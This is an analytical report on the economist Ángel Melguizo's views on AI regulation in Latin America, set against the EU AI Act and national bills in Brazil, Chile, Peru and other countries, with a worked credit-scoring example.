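# Ángel Melguizo on how Latin American countries should regulate artificial intelligence

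## Who Ángel Melguizo is and what the region's governments are deciding

Governments across Latin America are deciding whether to pass binding laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and, if they do, whose laws to follow as a model. Ángel Melguizo, a Spanish economist who has worked on the region for international organisations, for a telecommunications company and as a consultant, has taken part in that debate since at least 2022. That year he spoke in favour of Brazil's plans to regulate AI. In a later interview he argued that the region should connect more people to the internet and invest in AI at the same time. In a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors advise governments to strengthen their institutions, infrastructure and digital skills before adopting comprehensive AI laws. For some years he also advised UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on how Latin American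 countries could apply its ethical standard for AI.

The European Union is the obvious model for Latin American governments. It was the first territory in the world to approve a law on AI, according to *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi, 2026), which compares the two regions. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) reports that Peru was the first country in the region to legislate and that Chile's bill takes its inspiration from the EU. Some people want the region to set its own rules instead. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati warns in *Regulating AI on Latin America's Terms* that without them it will become "a regulatory colony of Silicon Valley and Brussels".

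Latin American governments will probably find it easier to pass an AI law than to enforce it. According to Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*, many countries in the region lack the technical expertise and resources to audit AI systems, for example to check whether a credit-scoring program turns down one group of applicants more often than it should. Capacity also varies widely between countries. The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index for 2024 puts Chile, Brazil and Uruguay in its top group, "pioneers", and Jamaica, Venezuela and Paraguay in its bottom group, "explorers".

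Most of the technology comes from abroad. *Connecting regions, closing gaps, building sovereignty* (Torreblanca, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper Melguizo co-wrote, reports 41 providers of cloud computing (computing power for rent) in the region against 308 in Europe. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market. Between 75% and 85% of the data circulating in South America passes through Miami, and Spanish accounts for less than 2% of the material on which developers train AI models. A regulator in Asunción or Quito can summon the local bank that uses a scoring model, but has much less power over the company that built it, which may not have an office in the country.

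### Career and interests

Melguizo worked on pensions and public finance before he turned to AI. He has a doctorate in public economics from the Complutense University of Madrid. The Wilson Center's speaker biography, *Ángel Melguizo*, lists early posts as an economist at the Spanish bank BBVA, where he worked on fiscal policy and pension reform, and as an adviser in the economic bureau of Spain's prime minister. He then coordinated pensions work at the Inter-American Development Bank, Latin America's main development lender. After that he ran the Latin American unit of the OECD Development Centre, part of the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies, and coordinated its flagship report on the region.

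He next became vice-president for external and regulatory affairs at AT&T's Latin American business, where he was responsible for the firm's position on digital regulation, mainly in eight countries and the Caribbean, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Ángel Melguizo*. During that time he was also elected president of ASIET, a telecommunications industry association. The Org's *Angel Melguizo* lists him as leaving AT&T in November 2021 and starting at UNESCO in May 2022, though an online staff directory is a weaker source for dates than an employer.

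He first worked at UNESCO as a regional adviser on AI and ethics. M360 Series' *Ángel Melguizo*, a conference biography from that period, describes the job as helping governments carry out UNESCO's standard, encouraging partnerships between public bodies and companies, and leading research. It also lists him as an external adviser to telecommunications and media companies. He later became UNESCO's senior adviser on the digital economy. In that role, according to the event organiser 4.events, he led the strategy of UNESCO's Business Council on AI ethics. Telefónica and Microsoft co-chair this group of companies, according to Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*.

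He became a partner at Argia, a consultancy on green technology and economics, in June 2023, according to The Org. His co-founder, Víctor Muñoz, is an industrial engineer who became the Colombian government's first chief information officer in 2018 and later, as secretary general of the presidency, oversaw the country's adoption of ethical frameworks for AI. The two often write together. Melguizo also held fellowships at two think tanks, the Inter-American Dialogue in Washington and the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). From April 2024 he advised Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, on digital diplomacy. The European Commission's *Role of special advisers* lists the appointment. It puts the average workload of such advisers at around 25 days a year and requires them to sign a declaration that they have no conflict of interest.

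Several of these posts have ended, though not every website has been updated. ECFR's *Ángel Melguizo* now lists him among the think tank's alumni and describes his work for UNESCO in the past tense. World Economic Forum's *Angel Melguizo* doesn't mention UNESCO and gives three current positions: partner at Argia, senior research adviser at the University of Oxford's TIDE Centre, which studies technology and industrialisation, and board member of the Centre for Latin America Convergence, a think tank. *Ángel Melguizo* on the opinion site Latinoamérica21 still introduces him as a senior UNESCO adviser, but "former adviser" is the safer description given the institutional pages.

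Most of the organisations on this list have a stake in what Latin American legislators decide. Telecommunications and software companies would have to comply with AI laws. UNESCO wants governments to adopt its standard, and the EU's strategy for digital development includes promoting European digital standards abroad. The 2025 paper on EU–Latin American cooperation received funding, disclosed in its first footnote, from Spain's foreign ministry under a programme that supports think tanks working on Spanish foreign-policy priorities. These ties don't show that Melguizo is wrong, but where his recommendations suit companies or the EU, readers should want support for them from people without such ties. He has also seen regulation from inside a regulated firm, an experience many writers on AI ethics lack.

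### What governments can choose from

The mildest option is soft law, meaning principles, declarations and recommendations that governments endorse but no court enforces. The main example in this debate is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the agency's member states adopted in Paris on 23 November 2021. The Spanish edition, *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), specifies that states apply it voluntarily. The Recommendation sets out values, principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, the environment, education and health. It covers every stage of an AI system's life, from research to shutdown. It avoids a fixed definition of AI because any definition would have to change along with the technology.

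Governments can, however, use both soft law and binding law. UNESCO recommends that each state give effect to the principles through "appropriate measures", including legislation where needed, so a government can endorse the Recommendation first and write a statute later. According to the preamble, attention to ethical risks should not hold back innovation and may open new opportunities for it.

UNESCO applies its principles to particular countries through a readiness assessment. A government and UNESCO's experts work through a long set of questions about the country's laws, economy, schools and research, social conditions and digital infrastructure, then recommend what to fix. There is no penalty for a poor result and no obligation to act on the findings. In October 2024, 18 of these assessments were under way in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to a news release distributed by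 Public (2024). UNESCO also works with CAF, the region's development bank. Torreblanca and colleagues credit that partnership with significant progress in about a dozen countries, including technical help in drafting AI policy and a mechanism through which ministers coordinate.

Risk-based regulation goes much further. It bans a few uses of AI, places strict obligations on risky ones and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The leading example is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sorts uses into four tiers of risk.

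| Tier in the AI Act | Legal effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban | Scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment |
| High risk | Permission under special duties | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | Permission with a duty to inform | A chatbot, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | No new duties | A spam filter |

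High-risk systems are lawful in the EU, although some secondary accounts confuse the top two tiers and describe these systems as forbidden. For example, a company may sell software in the EU that ranks job applicants if it manages the risks, uses suitable data, keeps technical documentation and designs the product so that a person can oversee it. The employer that uses the software also has duties. A Latin American country that copies the high-risk tier would therefore be committing itself to ongoing inspections, not a ban. Those inspections require auditors, whom many governments lack, according to Brookings.

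The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also had duties, which are separate from the four tiers. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk duties, and older commentary still gives that date, but it is not reliable. In November 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. For Latin American governments weighing the European model, the proposal is also a sign that the EU found its own timetable hard to keep, even with far larger administrations.

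A regulatory sandbox is a narrower tool that can be part of either approach. It is a temporary scheme in which firms or public bodies test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. A politician who supports one may want to help firms follow rules that have already been written, or to experiment before there are any. Spain's sandbox was meant to prepare companies for the AI Act, whose text already existed, by turning its requirements into practical guides. The director of AESIA, the country's AI supervisory agency, led the design and calls it the first regulatory sandbox in the EU. Paraguay's technology ministry proposed running sandboxes before the country had any specific AI law. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* criticises that plan because the tests would use real people's data without clear guarantees for them.

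### What he has published on regulation

Melguizo's record on AI regulation is short, and he co-wrote several of the longer texts. His earliest and most direct statement dates from June 2022, a few weeks after he began at UNESCO. It is a brief reply, written by him alone, to the title question of *Is Brazil Making the Right Moves in Regulating AI?* (2022), published in Latin America Advisor, a daily newsletter of the Inter-American Dialogue. He discusses only Brazil, supporting its effort to "advance regulations on AI" and mentioning that companies and governments there already use AI in decisions on job searches, credit, taxes and transfers. The AI Act, passed two years later, classes hiring and credit uses as high-risk.

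He speaks for himself at more length in *What AI's "Tectonic Change" Means for Latin America*, a podcast interview with the Americas Society/Council of the Americas (AS/COA). The undated page describes him as a partner at Argia, which suggests it dates from mid-2023 or later. Most of what AS/COA quotes from the interview is about connectivity and investment, and it touches on regulation only indirectly. So do his remarks on skills at the October 2024 meeting of UNESCO's Business Council, where he said that 70% of companies in the region face a significant gap. An undated column for Latinoamérica21, on AI that imitates nature, lists stronger regulation as one condition for the region to lead in that field, along with infrastructure and scientific cooperation.

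The co-written texts contain more about policy. In July 2023 Melguizo published a brief, *The EU and Latin America*, with Carla Hobbs, Muñoz and José Ignacio Torreblanca. It is listed on his page, *Ángel Melguizo*, on the website of the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). The paper by Torreblanca and colleagues followed in 2025, ahead of a summit between the two regions. Melguizo and Muñoz are two of its five authors, and its chapter on AI discusses what governments should have in place before they pass comprehensive laws. A joint paper is good evidence of a position Melguizo was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of what he would have written alone, since nothing in it indicates who drafted which passage.

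Melguizo has also written a book with Muñoz about AI and energy, *The Green Code*, which MWC Barcelona's *Angel Melguizo* lists as a recent publication. Muñoz has a public record on AI apart from their joint work, including the ethical frameworks he oversaw in the Colombian government. That record is evidence of Muñoz's views, but it doesn't establish Melguizo's opinion on points Melguizo has not addressed.

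## His case for regulating AI and investing in it at the same time

Melguizo has made this case in parts, over four years and for different audiences, and since 2025 he and his co-authors have also included energy in it. When he spoke of doing two things at once in a 2023 podcast, he meant connecting people and investing in AI. He has also called for regulation, so including it here is a reasonable interpretation of his work as a whole.

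### Why he wanted Brazil to legislate

In June 2022 Brazil's Senate was considering a bill on AI that the lower house had approved the previous September, and Latin America Advisor asked four people, including Melguizo, what it got right and what it lacked. Melguizo called Brazil a digital leader worldwide because of its progress in telecommunications, including 5G, and its start-ups, among them some leading financial-technology "unicorns" (private companies worth more than a billion dollars). He saw this success as the reason Brazil needed rules for AI.

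His examples of AI in use help explain why he wanted both regulation and investment. He wrote that Brazilian companies and public bodies already relied on AI for decisions about job searches, access to credit, taxes and transfers. He described these systems as a way to "optimize" decisions and didn't mention any case of harm, but a mistake could lead to somebody being wrongly denied a loan or a benefit. Governments handle taxes and transfers, so a law covering all his examples would apply to the state as well as companies.

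He wanted the result to be "economically, socially and politically sustainable", which he linked to respect for ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity. He didn't explain how a legislator would apply this test. It could mean that companies can afford to comply, that the law treats people fairly and that it would survive a change of government, but supporters of almost any bill could claim these things.

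He approved of the bill's principles, which covered data privacy, transparency, the reliability and security of systems, and a guarantee of human intervention. He also liked its flexibility, given how fast the technology was changing. He thought it should explicitly require a gender perspective, to avoid biased databases and algorithms. He also suggested a permanent advisory group of experts and international organisations, naming UNESCO, the OECD, CAF and the Inter-American Development Bank but not mentioning consumer groups or trade unions. Three of the four organisations he named had employed him before or employed him at the time.

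The other respondents put more weight on industry's concerns. Husani Durans de Jesus of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted risk-based rules and wanted transparency clearly defined before it was required. Karim Lesina of the telecommunications company Millicom favoured sandboxes, while the consultant Ernesto Haikewitsch argued that a lack of regulation can itself hold back innovation. Durans de Jesus added that the Senate had already appointed a commission of legal scholars to write a new text by December. Melguizo's praise was therefore for a flexible bill of principles that was about to change, and it doesn't show what he would think of a stricter one.

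### Connecting people and investing in AI together

In the July 2023 podcast, Melguizo argued that Latin America had to expand connectivity and invest in AI now, at the same time: "It's not 'first connect Latin America and then invest in AI.'" He estimated that roughly a third of the population lacked the connectivity or the skills to benefit from AI. According to AS/COA, some 40% of Latin American homes had no fixed broadband at the time, and the Inter-American Development Bank put the cost of closing the digital gap at $50 billion.

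The best argument for this is that companies won't wait for better internet infrastructure before adopting AI. AS/COA reported that 45% of businesses in the region were already using it in 2022. If governments leave AI policy until everyone is online, people who are already connected will adopt the technology anyway, and the rest will fall further behind. But spending on AI while neglecting internet access would waste much of the benefit. *AI, Biodiversity and Energy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Lebdioui, Melguizo and Muñoz, 2025) cites research suggesting that poor connectivity and weak digital skills could affect half of the region's jobs that stand to gain from AI.

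Melguizo doesn't address how a government with a fixed budget should divide its money between rural networks and computing centres if it does both now.

The numbers from the podcast page are also out of date, and at least one was doubtful from the start. AS/COA put ChatGPT's users in Latin America at about 300 million within eight months of its launch, which would have been nearly half the region's population. The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), which the region's governments approved, reports significant progress on internet access and download speeds but large gaps in computing capacity. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper based on contributions from 30 civil society and academic organisations, still describes connectivity as insufficient, especially in rural areas.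 It also cites the 2025 edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, which found that the region receives only 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, though it has about 8% of the world's population. Basic AI literacy is spreading faster than specialist training.

This evidence suggests that shortages of computing power, capital and specialists now hold the region back at least as much as missing cables do, though it isn't directly comparable with the broadband and business figures from 2022 and 2023. These shortages also take years to fix, which strengthens his case against waiting.

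### Energy as a reason for rules

Regulation has a different purpose in the texts on energy. Melguizo wrote *From whales to algorithms* with Muñoz and Amir Lebdioui, who directs Oxford's TIDE Centre. Latinoamérica21 published the article, as did the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) on 26 August 2025. The three recommend biomimicry, or copying designs from nature, such as modelling a data centre's cooling on a termite mound. When they call the region's rules "insufficient or outdated", they mean obstacles to sharing biodiversity data, not rules on hiring or credit.

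They also want governments to set sustainability standards, fund research across disciplines, secure sovereignty over environmental data and create regional hubs for engineers, biologists and entrepreneurs. They write that it would be "naïve" to leave the necessary investment to the market, because so many companies put immediate profit first. This is the clearest statement in Melguizo's published work that private investment alone won't produce the AI the region needs.

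The evidence of environmental harm is solid. According to the article, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft emitted 62% more greenhouse gases from their operations in 2023 than in 2020 and used 78% more electricity. Their electricity use totalled more than 100 terawatt-hours, about as much as Colombia and the Dominican Republic use in a year. Data centres have also caused disputes over water in Chile, Mexico and Uruguay. The longer paper by Lebdioui and colleagues is more balanced than the article. It includes an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand this decade. On the economic benefits, the article gives only an estimate that AI could contribute up to 5.4% of the region's GDP by 2030. The paper traces that figure to a 2018 McKinsey study and also gives a more recent estimate of 1.03%.

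*The Green Code*, his 2026 book with Muñoz, extends the energy argument. In *Infraestructuras digitales y sostenibilidad 4.0*, a set of slides for an event in Santander, Balmaseda, Melguizo and Muñoz (2026) draw on the book to correct some common beliefs. They point out, for example, that more efficient chips will not solve the problem because demand is growing faster than efficiency. The book also calls for an "Industrial Policy 4.0", which the slides describe as planning digital infrastructure, energy, finance and skills together instead of treating digital policy as a branch of telecommunications.

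The slides support this with an economic model in which electricity limits what digital equipment can produce:

effective technology capital = S^θ × installed technology capital

S is the share of the equipment's electricity needs that the available supply covers, and θ is how sensitive the equipment is to a shortage. If a country has 80% of the electricity it needs and θ is 1, a fifth of its digital capital produces nothing. In the most ambitious scenario, a "Green AI Valley", the region captures a quarter of world demand for advanced computing. Its GDP in 2035 is then 15.4% above the baseline if there is enough power but only 7.6% above it if there isn't, because demand outgrows the region's spare electricity in 2031.

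These results depend on generous assumptions. Latin America receives about 1% of the world's AI investment and is far from having a quarter of the world's advanced computing. The estimate of spare electricity compares 545 gigawatts of installed capacity with peak demand of about 233, but solar panels produce nothing at night and hydroelectric dams produce less in a drought. The model better supports the warning that data centres without power are a poor investment. It has no variable for regulation, so it can't show whether rules help or hurt growth.

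The rules Balmaseda and colleagues propose are mostly about disclosure. They want common standards for reporting the energy and water that digital infrastructure uses, since customers can't reward efficient companies without comparable data. They also point to Redata, a Brazilian scheme that combines regulation with investment by offering data centres tax incentives on condition that they meet verifiable targets for renewable electricity, water efficiency and local research.

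### The argument and its evidence

Together, the texts support the conclusion that Latin American governments should regulate AI and invest in it now, and work with their neighbours on both. Several of the premises come from joint publications.

| Premise | Where it appears | Evidence in those texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI already influences decisions on jobs, credit, taxes and benefits | His own answer in Latin America Advisor | Examples from Brazil, without data |
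| The region would lose a great deal by waiting | His interview with AS/COA; joint texts | GDP forecasts that differ widely |
| People need connections and skills to benefit | His interview with AS/COA; joint texts | Estimates of the digital gap and of the jobs it affects |
| The market alone won't deliver sustainable AI | Joint article in Latinoamérica21 | Company data on emissions, electricity and water |
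| Good rules can attract investment | Joint paper by Lebdioui and colleagues | No direct evidence |
| Countries should cooperate on rules and research | His interview with AS/COA; joint texts | Mostly assertion |

The argument depends most on the claim that good rules can attract investment. If rules drive investors away, a government that regulates and invests at the same time is working against itself. Lebdioui and colleagues write that a regulatory environment favourable to "responsible innovation" can bring in foreign partners and capital, but don't test this. Their evidence that "policies matter" includes large subsidies, such as the $369 billion for energy and climate in the United States' 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Companies' response to subsidies doesn't show that they would welcome, or even tolerate, a duty to audit hiring software. Argentina's government has encouraged a lack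 of regulation in the hope that this will make the country an AI hub, according to Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*.

Melguizo's positions on timing are also in some tension. He rejects the idea that work on connectivity and investment in AI must happen one after the other. Yet the 2025 paper on EU–Latin American cooperation, which he co-signed, recommends building institutions and skills first and passing comprehensive legislation afterwards. The two positions are compatible if governments adopt narrow rules early, such as reporting standards for data centres, and broad ones once they can enforce them. On that reading, Brazil could legislate sooner than most because it already had the digital industry and the data protection law he praised. Melguizo hasn't made this argument himself.

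### Whether the region has a "coalition of the good"

According to AS/COA's description of the podcast, Melguizo also sees an urgent need for a "coalition of the good" on AI regulation. The description doesn't specify the coalition's members or rules, or whether it would include companies and civil society as well as governments.

In October 2023, three months after the podcast, ministers from the region met in Santiago with support from UNESCO and CAF and adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), which is close to Melguizo's position. The ministers wanted more investment in AI, shared computing capacity and a balance between regulating risks in advance and encouraging innovation. On legislation, they agreed only to begin analysing whether new legal frameworks were needed. They also set up a working group that was meant to lead to an intergovernmental council on AI.

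Seventeen countries signed a parallel text, the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), in August 2024, pledging to promote AI governance, exchange good practices and seek common positions abroad. The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) followed two months later and reaffirmed the region's commitment to human rights and innovation. The practical measures were in the accompanying *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025*. Governments gave themselves 12 months to map the region's AI rules, develop a method for drafting and supervising new ones, and study both the demand for high-performance computing and AI's environmental risks. UNESCO and CAF would help any country that wanted to apply the drafting method.

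The most recent meeting took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. The OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists another 12-month roadmap, for 2026–2027, which includes a group of specialists on disinformation, a guide for responding to incidents and a regional standard for data infrastructure. Ministers made the working group permanent and assigned it to monitor progress. They also committed to annual summits, though they had planned yearly meetings after Montevideo too, and the next one took place 20 months later.

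These commitments are all soft law. Levy Daniel, a researcher at Argentina's University of San Andrés, objected in February 2025 that there was no mechanism to make countries keep to the principles, and that a new government could drop what its predecessor had signed. She also found that the first roadmap didn't address AI safety. Globethics calls for binding international instruments, bans on systems incompatible with human rights, independent audits, and ratification of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. It agrees with Melguizo that connectivity and digital literacy belong at the centre of AI governance, with funding and measurable targets.

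Other critics think the summits have neglected important subjects. In SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, welcomes the work on disinformation but notes that the word "sovereignty" doesn't appear in the Santo Domingo agreement. Luciana Benotti of the National University of Córdoba in Argentina wants countries in the region to address the exploitation of workers together. Gisselle Burbano, UNESCO's head of AI ethics for the region, suggests judging the process by how many countries turn their commitments into public policy.

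By that measure there is some progress, mostly preparatory. Globethics lists eight countries and territories that have published UNESCO readiness assessments since April 2025, and six that had already completed theirs.

A stricter coalition would probably have to be smaller. Brazil, which favours regulation, and Argentina, which doesn't, both signed the Cartagena text, as did Cuba, a one-party state that would struggle to meet the "democratic values" standard Melguizo set in 2022. Governments that differ this much can share research and training, but they are unlikely to accept the same enforceable limits on what companies and states may do with AI.

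## How closely national AI laws should follow the European Union

Melguizo has not said in his own name how closely Latin American laws should follow the AI Act. He comes closest in a 2025 paper on EU–Latin American cooperation, which he wrote with José Ignacio Torreblanca, Irene Sánchez, Manuel Acevedo and Víctor Muñoz for ECFR and Spain's Fundación Carolina. The five want the two regions' data protection rules to converge. They recommend dialogue on AI and help with national AI strategies, but they don't ask any country to copy the AI Act, which their chapter on AI never mentions.

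### What the five authors recommend

Torreblanca and colleagues argue for working with Europe mainly on geopolitical grounds. They say both regions depend on American and Chinese technology and face pressure from both powers, so each has a reason to look for another partner. They want to build on the EU-LAC Digital Alliance, a cooperation programme on digital policy and infrastructure that the two regions launched in March 2023. The Alliance holds policy dialogues on subjects including AI, extends a submarine cable that links research networks, shares satellite data for disaster prevention and supports start-ups. Only the dialogues concern regulation, and they are not binding.

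Melguizo and his co-authors think the Alliance is badly run. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) represents the region, but it holds summits with the EU only every two years and can do little to lead between them. On the European side, the Commission's departments and the member states coordinate poorly, and EU delegations in the region lack staff. They propose a permanent coordinating body under CELAC, more resources for the delegations and digital cooperation clauses in existing trade agreements. They also suggest that an EU-funded cybersecurity centre in Santo Domingo could host dialogues on AI regulation.

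They are much more specific about data protection. They propose structured talks between the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, the European Data Protection Board and national authorities, with "regulatory convergence" as a stated aim. They also want more countries to obtain adequacy decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Such a decision means the European Commission has found that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, so companies can send data there without extra safeguards. Argentina and Uruguay already had one when the paper came out, and the authors expected Brazil to follow soon.

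On AI laws, they recommend the phased approach described earlier, which builds capacity before introducing comprehensive legislation. The closest they come to calling for convergence is asking for "regulatory compatibility" with Brazil on joint projects, including supercomputing and ethical AI. They also expect influence to run in both directions, and think the EU could learn from Chile and Colombia, which have taken up neuro-rights to protect people's brain activity and the data drawn from it.

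The five give no test for when a country is ready to legislate, which is the weak point in their advice. A government could follow it by training inspectors for three years and then legislating, but it could also comply on paper without ever legislating.

### Where the national laws stand

Several countries have gone ahead anyway, by quite different routes.

| Country | Legal status | Risk tiers | Who enforces |
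|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, passed by the Senate in December 2024 and still in the lower house in November 2026 | Yes | Sector regulators, with the data protection agency as coordinator |
| Chile | Government bill of 2024, sent to the Senate by the lower house in late 2025 | Yes, four | The new data protection agency |
| Peru | Law of 2023, with a detailed regulation in effect since January 2026 | Yes, in the regulation | The digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office |
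| El Salvador | Law of 2025 | No, the law mainly promotes AI | A national AI agency |
| Mexico | Dozens of initiatives, but no general AI law by the end of 2025 | In some initiatives | Nobody yet |

Brazil has the region's largest economy, so its choice will matter to its neighbours. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March, according to the Senado Federal's official record. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the deputy in charge of the bill had not finished his report and the Chamber still needed to talk to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later Congress postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo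 legal* (2026). By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The bill had still not moved by 23 November. The columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of deputies aligned with the big technology companies. He says the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible and then, when they no longer can, to strip the text of substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation. This is an opinion column, and Motta's explanation was more mundane, but both describe a political obstacle rather than a shortage of inspectors.

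The Senate's text has the same basic structure as the AI Act, though it calls the banned tier "excessive" risk. Enforcement would be more decentralised. Existing sector regulators would keep the main role, and a new national system would supervise only activities that have no regulator, according to Brasil de Fato. The data protection agency, ANPD, would coordinate that system.

Chile's bill is even closer to the European law, with four tiers from unacceptable risk down to no evident risk. Peru's 2023 law is short, promotes AI and sets out principles, and the government added risk tiers by decree two years later. El Salvador chose to promote AI rather than control it, and gave the work to an agency that is supposed to encourage AI as well as oversee it. Mexico, by contrast, abolished its independent data protection authority in 2025 and transferred the work to a government ministry. The authority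 would have been an obvious candidate to enforce an AI law.

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to other countries through trade or through imitation by their lawmakers. In Latin America it has so far worked mostly through imitation, and lawmakers have copied the structure of the AI Act more closely than its contents.

### One loan application under four sets of rules

When Melguizo backed regulation in Brazil in 2022, one of the AI uses he named was credit. Suppose a bank buys software to score applicants for personal loans, and one applicant scores too low to qualify.

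In the EU, this system is high-risk because the AI Act's list covers software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The developer has the same duties as the maker of the hiring software described earlier, and it can carry out the conformity assessment itself. The bank must keep the system's logs, tell applicants that it is using the software and assign competent staff to oversee it. Before first using the system, the bank must also assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights. That assessment covers how often the bank will use the system, which groups it may affect and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The rejected applicant can ask for an explanation. The Commission has proposed delaying most of these duties, but not removing credit from the list.

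The 2023 version of Brazil's bill also classed the assessment of people's credit rating and ability to take on debt as high-risk, and the law firm Campos Thomaz (2023) warned financial-technology companies that it would affect them directly. Credit scoring was no longer on the high-risk list in the text that a Senate committee was considering in May 2024, and the consumer group Idec (2024) called the omission a gap. In Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), more than 50 civil society organisations asked the Chamber to put credit scoring back. They cited studies showing a high risk of unfair discrimination and argued that people need credit to exercise other rights.

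Under the Senate's text, the Brazilian bank would have fairly light duties. If a system is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose, the company would have to inform people about their interaction with it, protect their data and not discriminate, according to CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society representatives that steers Brazil's internet policy. CGI.br adds that other laws already contain some of these rights. For instance, the rejected applicant can ask for a review of an automated credit decision under the 2018 data protection law.

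The bank would not have to work out which tier its software belongs to, because Article 12 of the bill makes this preliminary assessment optional. Companies that do it would receive benefits, such as priority treatment in later conformity checks. In the EU, a developer that believes its product is an exception to the high-risk list has to document why. Brazilian regulators could later add credit scoring to Brazil's high-risk list, after public consultation and a study of the regulatory impact.

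Chile has not yet decided whether to treat credit scoring as high-risk AI. The bill that the government introduced in 2024 defines high risk in general terms, such as a significant danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, and leaves the list of systems to a later regulation. If the list includes credit scoring, duties on data, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight would apply, much as in the EU. If it doesn't, a credit applicant would have to rely on Chile's new data protection law, which also limits fully automated decisions.

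Surprisingly, Peru's rules on using AI to assess creditworthiness are closer to the EU's than Brazil's are, although Brazil's bill is longer and more elaborate. Peru's 2025 regulation treats this use as high-risk, so a bank in Lima has to tell applicants about the system, keep records of how it works and provide for human oversight. These obligations are less extensive than the EU's, but they are already law, with deadlines staggered by sector.

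This change matters more for Melguizo's position than the number of tiers, because the bill the Senate passed barely regulates a use of AI that he had cited as a reason to legislate. He has not commented on the change.

### What a country gains by converging

Supporters of convergence usually argue first from trade. Torreblanca and colleagues cite an estimate that, with the Mercosur agreement in force, the EU would have free trade agreements with countries producing 94% of the region's GDP, compared with 44% for the United States and 14% for China. A company that already meets European standards at home can sell to Europe at little extra cost.

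The argument is strong for data protection, because a country that changes its law can get a concrete reward, an adequacy decision. The AI Act offers no similar reward. A Chilean developer that sells credit-scoring software in Spain has the same duties under the Act whether or not Chile has a similar law. At most, a Chilean version would let the developer prepare much the same documents for both markets, which would not help a firm that sells only in Chile. The five authors were therefore right to ask for convergence on data first.

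Legal certainty is a better reason to follow the EU. The authors say that uneven and sometimes poor regulation holds back foreign investment, and they recommend reducing the differences between countries. A start-up in Montevideo that wants customers in five countries would prefer one set of definitions to five. But Latin American governments could get most of the same benefit by agreeing on their own common rules, though they have a poor record of reaching enforceable agreements, and borrowing a finished text is quicker than negotiating a new one.

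The third argument is that the two regions share a commitment to rights. They do in principle, but their rules can still differ in detail. Brazil's bill and the AI Act both restrict police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The AI Act lets police use it to look for suspects only in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Brazil's bill allows it when someone is caught committing a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, and to carry out arrest warrants. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants a complete ban on its use for public security, because false matches have led to wrongful detentions in Brazil and put Black people at particular risk.

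The main objection to imported rules is sound, but it doesn't settle whether legislators should add duties or remove them. Levy Yeyati, who warned of a regulatory colony, wants the region to write its own rules. Local needs may justify stricter rules than Europe's for facial recognition in Brazil, although critics of Brussels often assume that locally written rules would be lighter. Copyright is another example, since the Senate's AI bill includes a section on authors' rights, which CGI.br considers indispensable.

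Following Europe may also lead to trade conflict with the United States. Leitão reports that twenty Republican members of Congress asked the White House to make Brazil's bill on competition in digital markets a priority in all trade negotiations with the country. President Trump has also threatened a 100% tariff on countries that tax American companies' digital services. Neither action concerns Brazil's AI bill, though the same companies oppose both that bill and the competition bill. Leitão concludes that Brazil should act alongside the Europeans, because it would hardly have the same strength alone. Smaller countries have even less bargaining power, which could make them more eager to align with Europe or more afraid to do so.

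Torreblanca and colleagues, who favour a partnership with the EU, describe the budgets and projects of its Global Gateway investment programme as "extremely modest" and acknowledge that Latin Americans don't see the EU as a technological benchmark. A government that adopts EU rules expecting money in return may be disappointed.

### Whether regulators and firms can carry the duties

The most serious objection is practical. Brookings found a shortage of auditors, and if the regulator can't tell good documentation from bad, honest companies bear the cost of the paperwork while careless ones ignore it. Small firms may not have a lawyer or a compliance department.

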